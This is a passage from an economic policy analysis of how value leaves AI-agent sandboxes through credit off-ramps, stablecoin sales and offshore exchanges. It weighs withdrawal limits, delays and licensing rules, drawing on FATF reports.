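Deployers can take value out of a sandbox without exchanging credits for dollars directly. A deployer could spend leftover credits on agents that write software, then sell the software to an ordinary business for dollars. The payment would look to the bank like any other invoice payment. Deployers could do the same with data, advertising or computing time.

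Suppose deployers can get half of face value this way. With a limit of 30 a month at the off-ramp, the strict platform returns 64.35 and the open one 44, so the deployer still has no reason to move. The destination rule would therefore keep operators from competing to loosen their conversion rules. It would do little to insulate the human economy, because goods and services worth 70 in credits would still leave the strict sandbox every month.

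Peer-to-peer sales are more damaging because they help the open platform in particular. Its deployer can withdraw 72 in stablecoins, convert 30 through an off-ramp and sell the other 42 to someone who pays by bank transfer. If the buyer pays 85% of face value, the open platform returns about 52.6, close to the 57.6 it offered before any rule. The strict platform's leftover credits can't be withdrawn, so its return is still 29.7 if they are worthless there. The open platform returns more than the strict one whenever buyers pay more than about 17% of face value, before switching costs.

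A destination rule would therefore work much better if operators also limited what leaves their sandboxes. The rule would also have to cover shops that accept stablecoins directly, or deployers could spend the 42 there. Stablecoin issuers could give governments some help, since many can freeze tokens in a suspicious wallet. But criminals adapt to freezing as well. FATF describes a Cambodian financial group that launched its own dollar stablecoin, marketed as impossible to freeze, after another issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to the group.

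### What honest deployers would pay

A tight limit mostly affects people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose 100 deployers could each withdraw $320 a month, one of them is a thief, and the off-ramp limit is $150 a month. If the thief earns the same as everyone else, the limit holds back $16,830 a month from the 99 honest deployers and $170 from the thief.

Thieves may take far more than that, and a higher limit would catch them with less burden on honest deployers. A limit of $5,000 a month wouldn't affect the bookkeeper, but a thief with $1 million would need more than 16 years to cash out under one name. European bank regulators similarly exempt banks that have only small exposures to the risk being regulated. But a limit that few deployers ever reach does little to restrain the total flow of money out of sandboxes.

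A delay gives victims time to complain and costs honest deployers little. At 1% interest a month, waiting 30 days for $320 costs $3.20. If the delay applied at every off-ramp, lenient operators could not compete by paying faster. Identity checks are a small burden for most people, but they could shut out honest deployers who lack an accepted document or don't want to hand over biometric data.

### Whether off-ramps would race instead

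Off-ramps earn fees on what they convert, so they have the same incentive as sandbox operators to loosen their rules. Deployers may switch between off-ramps even more readily than between sandboxes, because an agent keeps its reputation and customers whichever exchange its deployer uses. In the game, *b* could therefore be higher for off-ramps than for sandboxes.

FATF reports that some offshore crypto firms already do this, lowering their identity checks and charging less because they spend less on compliance. Some advise customers to hide their location or give false information. Others pose as ordinary customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, then reach the banking system by passing their own clients' transactions through those accounts. An off-ramp with strict checks could therefore convert money for one with lax checks without knowing it.

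Governments have better tools against off-ramps than against distant sandboxes. Some now require a licence from any crypto company that actively serves their residents, wherever it is based. In FATF's survey, 39 of the 114 jurisdictions with licensing or registration requirements also applied them to certain offshore companies. Binance came under American law because it had American customers. If a company ignores these requirements, authorities can have its app removed from app stores or cut off its access to local banks and payment firms.

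The race would therefore probably shift partly to off-ramps, and it would move more slowly where a single authority can impose rules on every off-ramp that pays into local banks. I infer this from crypto regulation, where the travel rule's record suggests that many authorities would pass such rules long before enforcing them.

Countries could also compete. A deployer might set up a company in a country with no limit, convert its earnings there and send the dollars home as a dividend. To prevent this, the limit would have to follow the agent's ultimate owner, much as the bank buffer follows a loan's guarantor. The deployer's home country could then count the foreign conversion against its own limit, if the other country shared its records.

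If only one country adopted such a rule, it could restrain its own residents and the off-ramps that serve them. It could do much less for residents robbed by an agent whose deployer lives and cashes out in another country.
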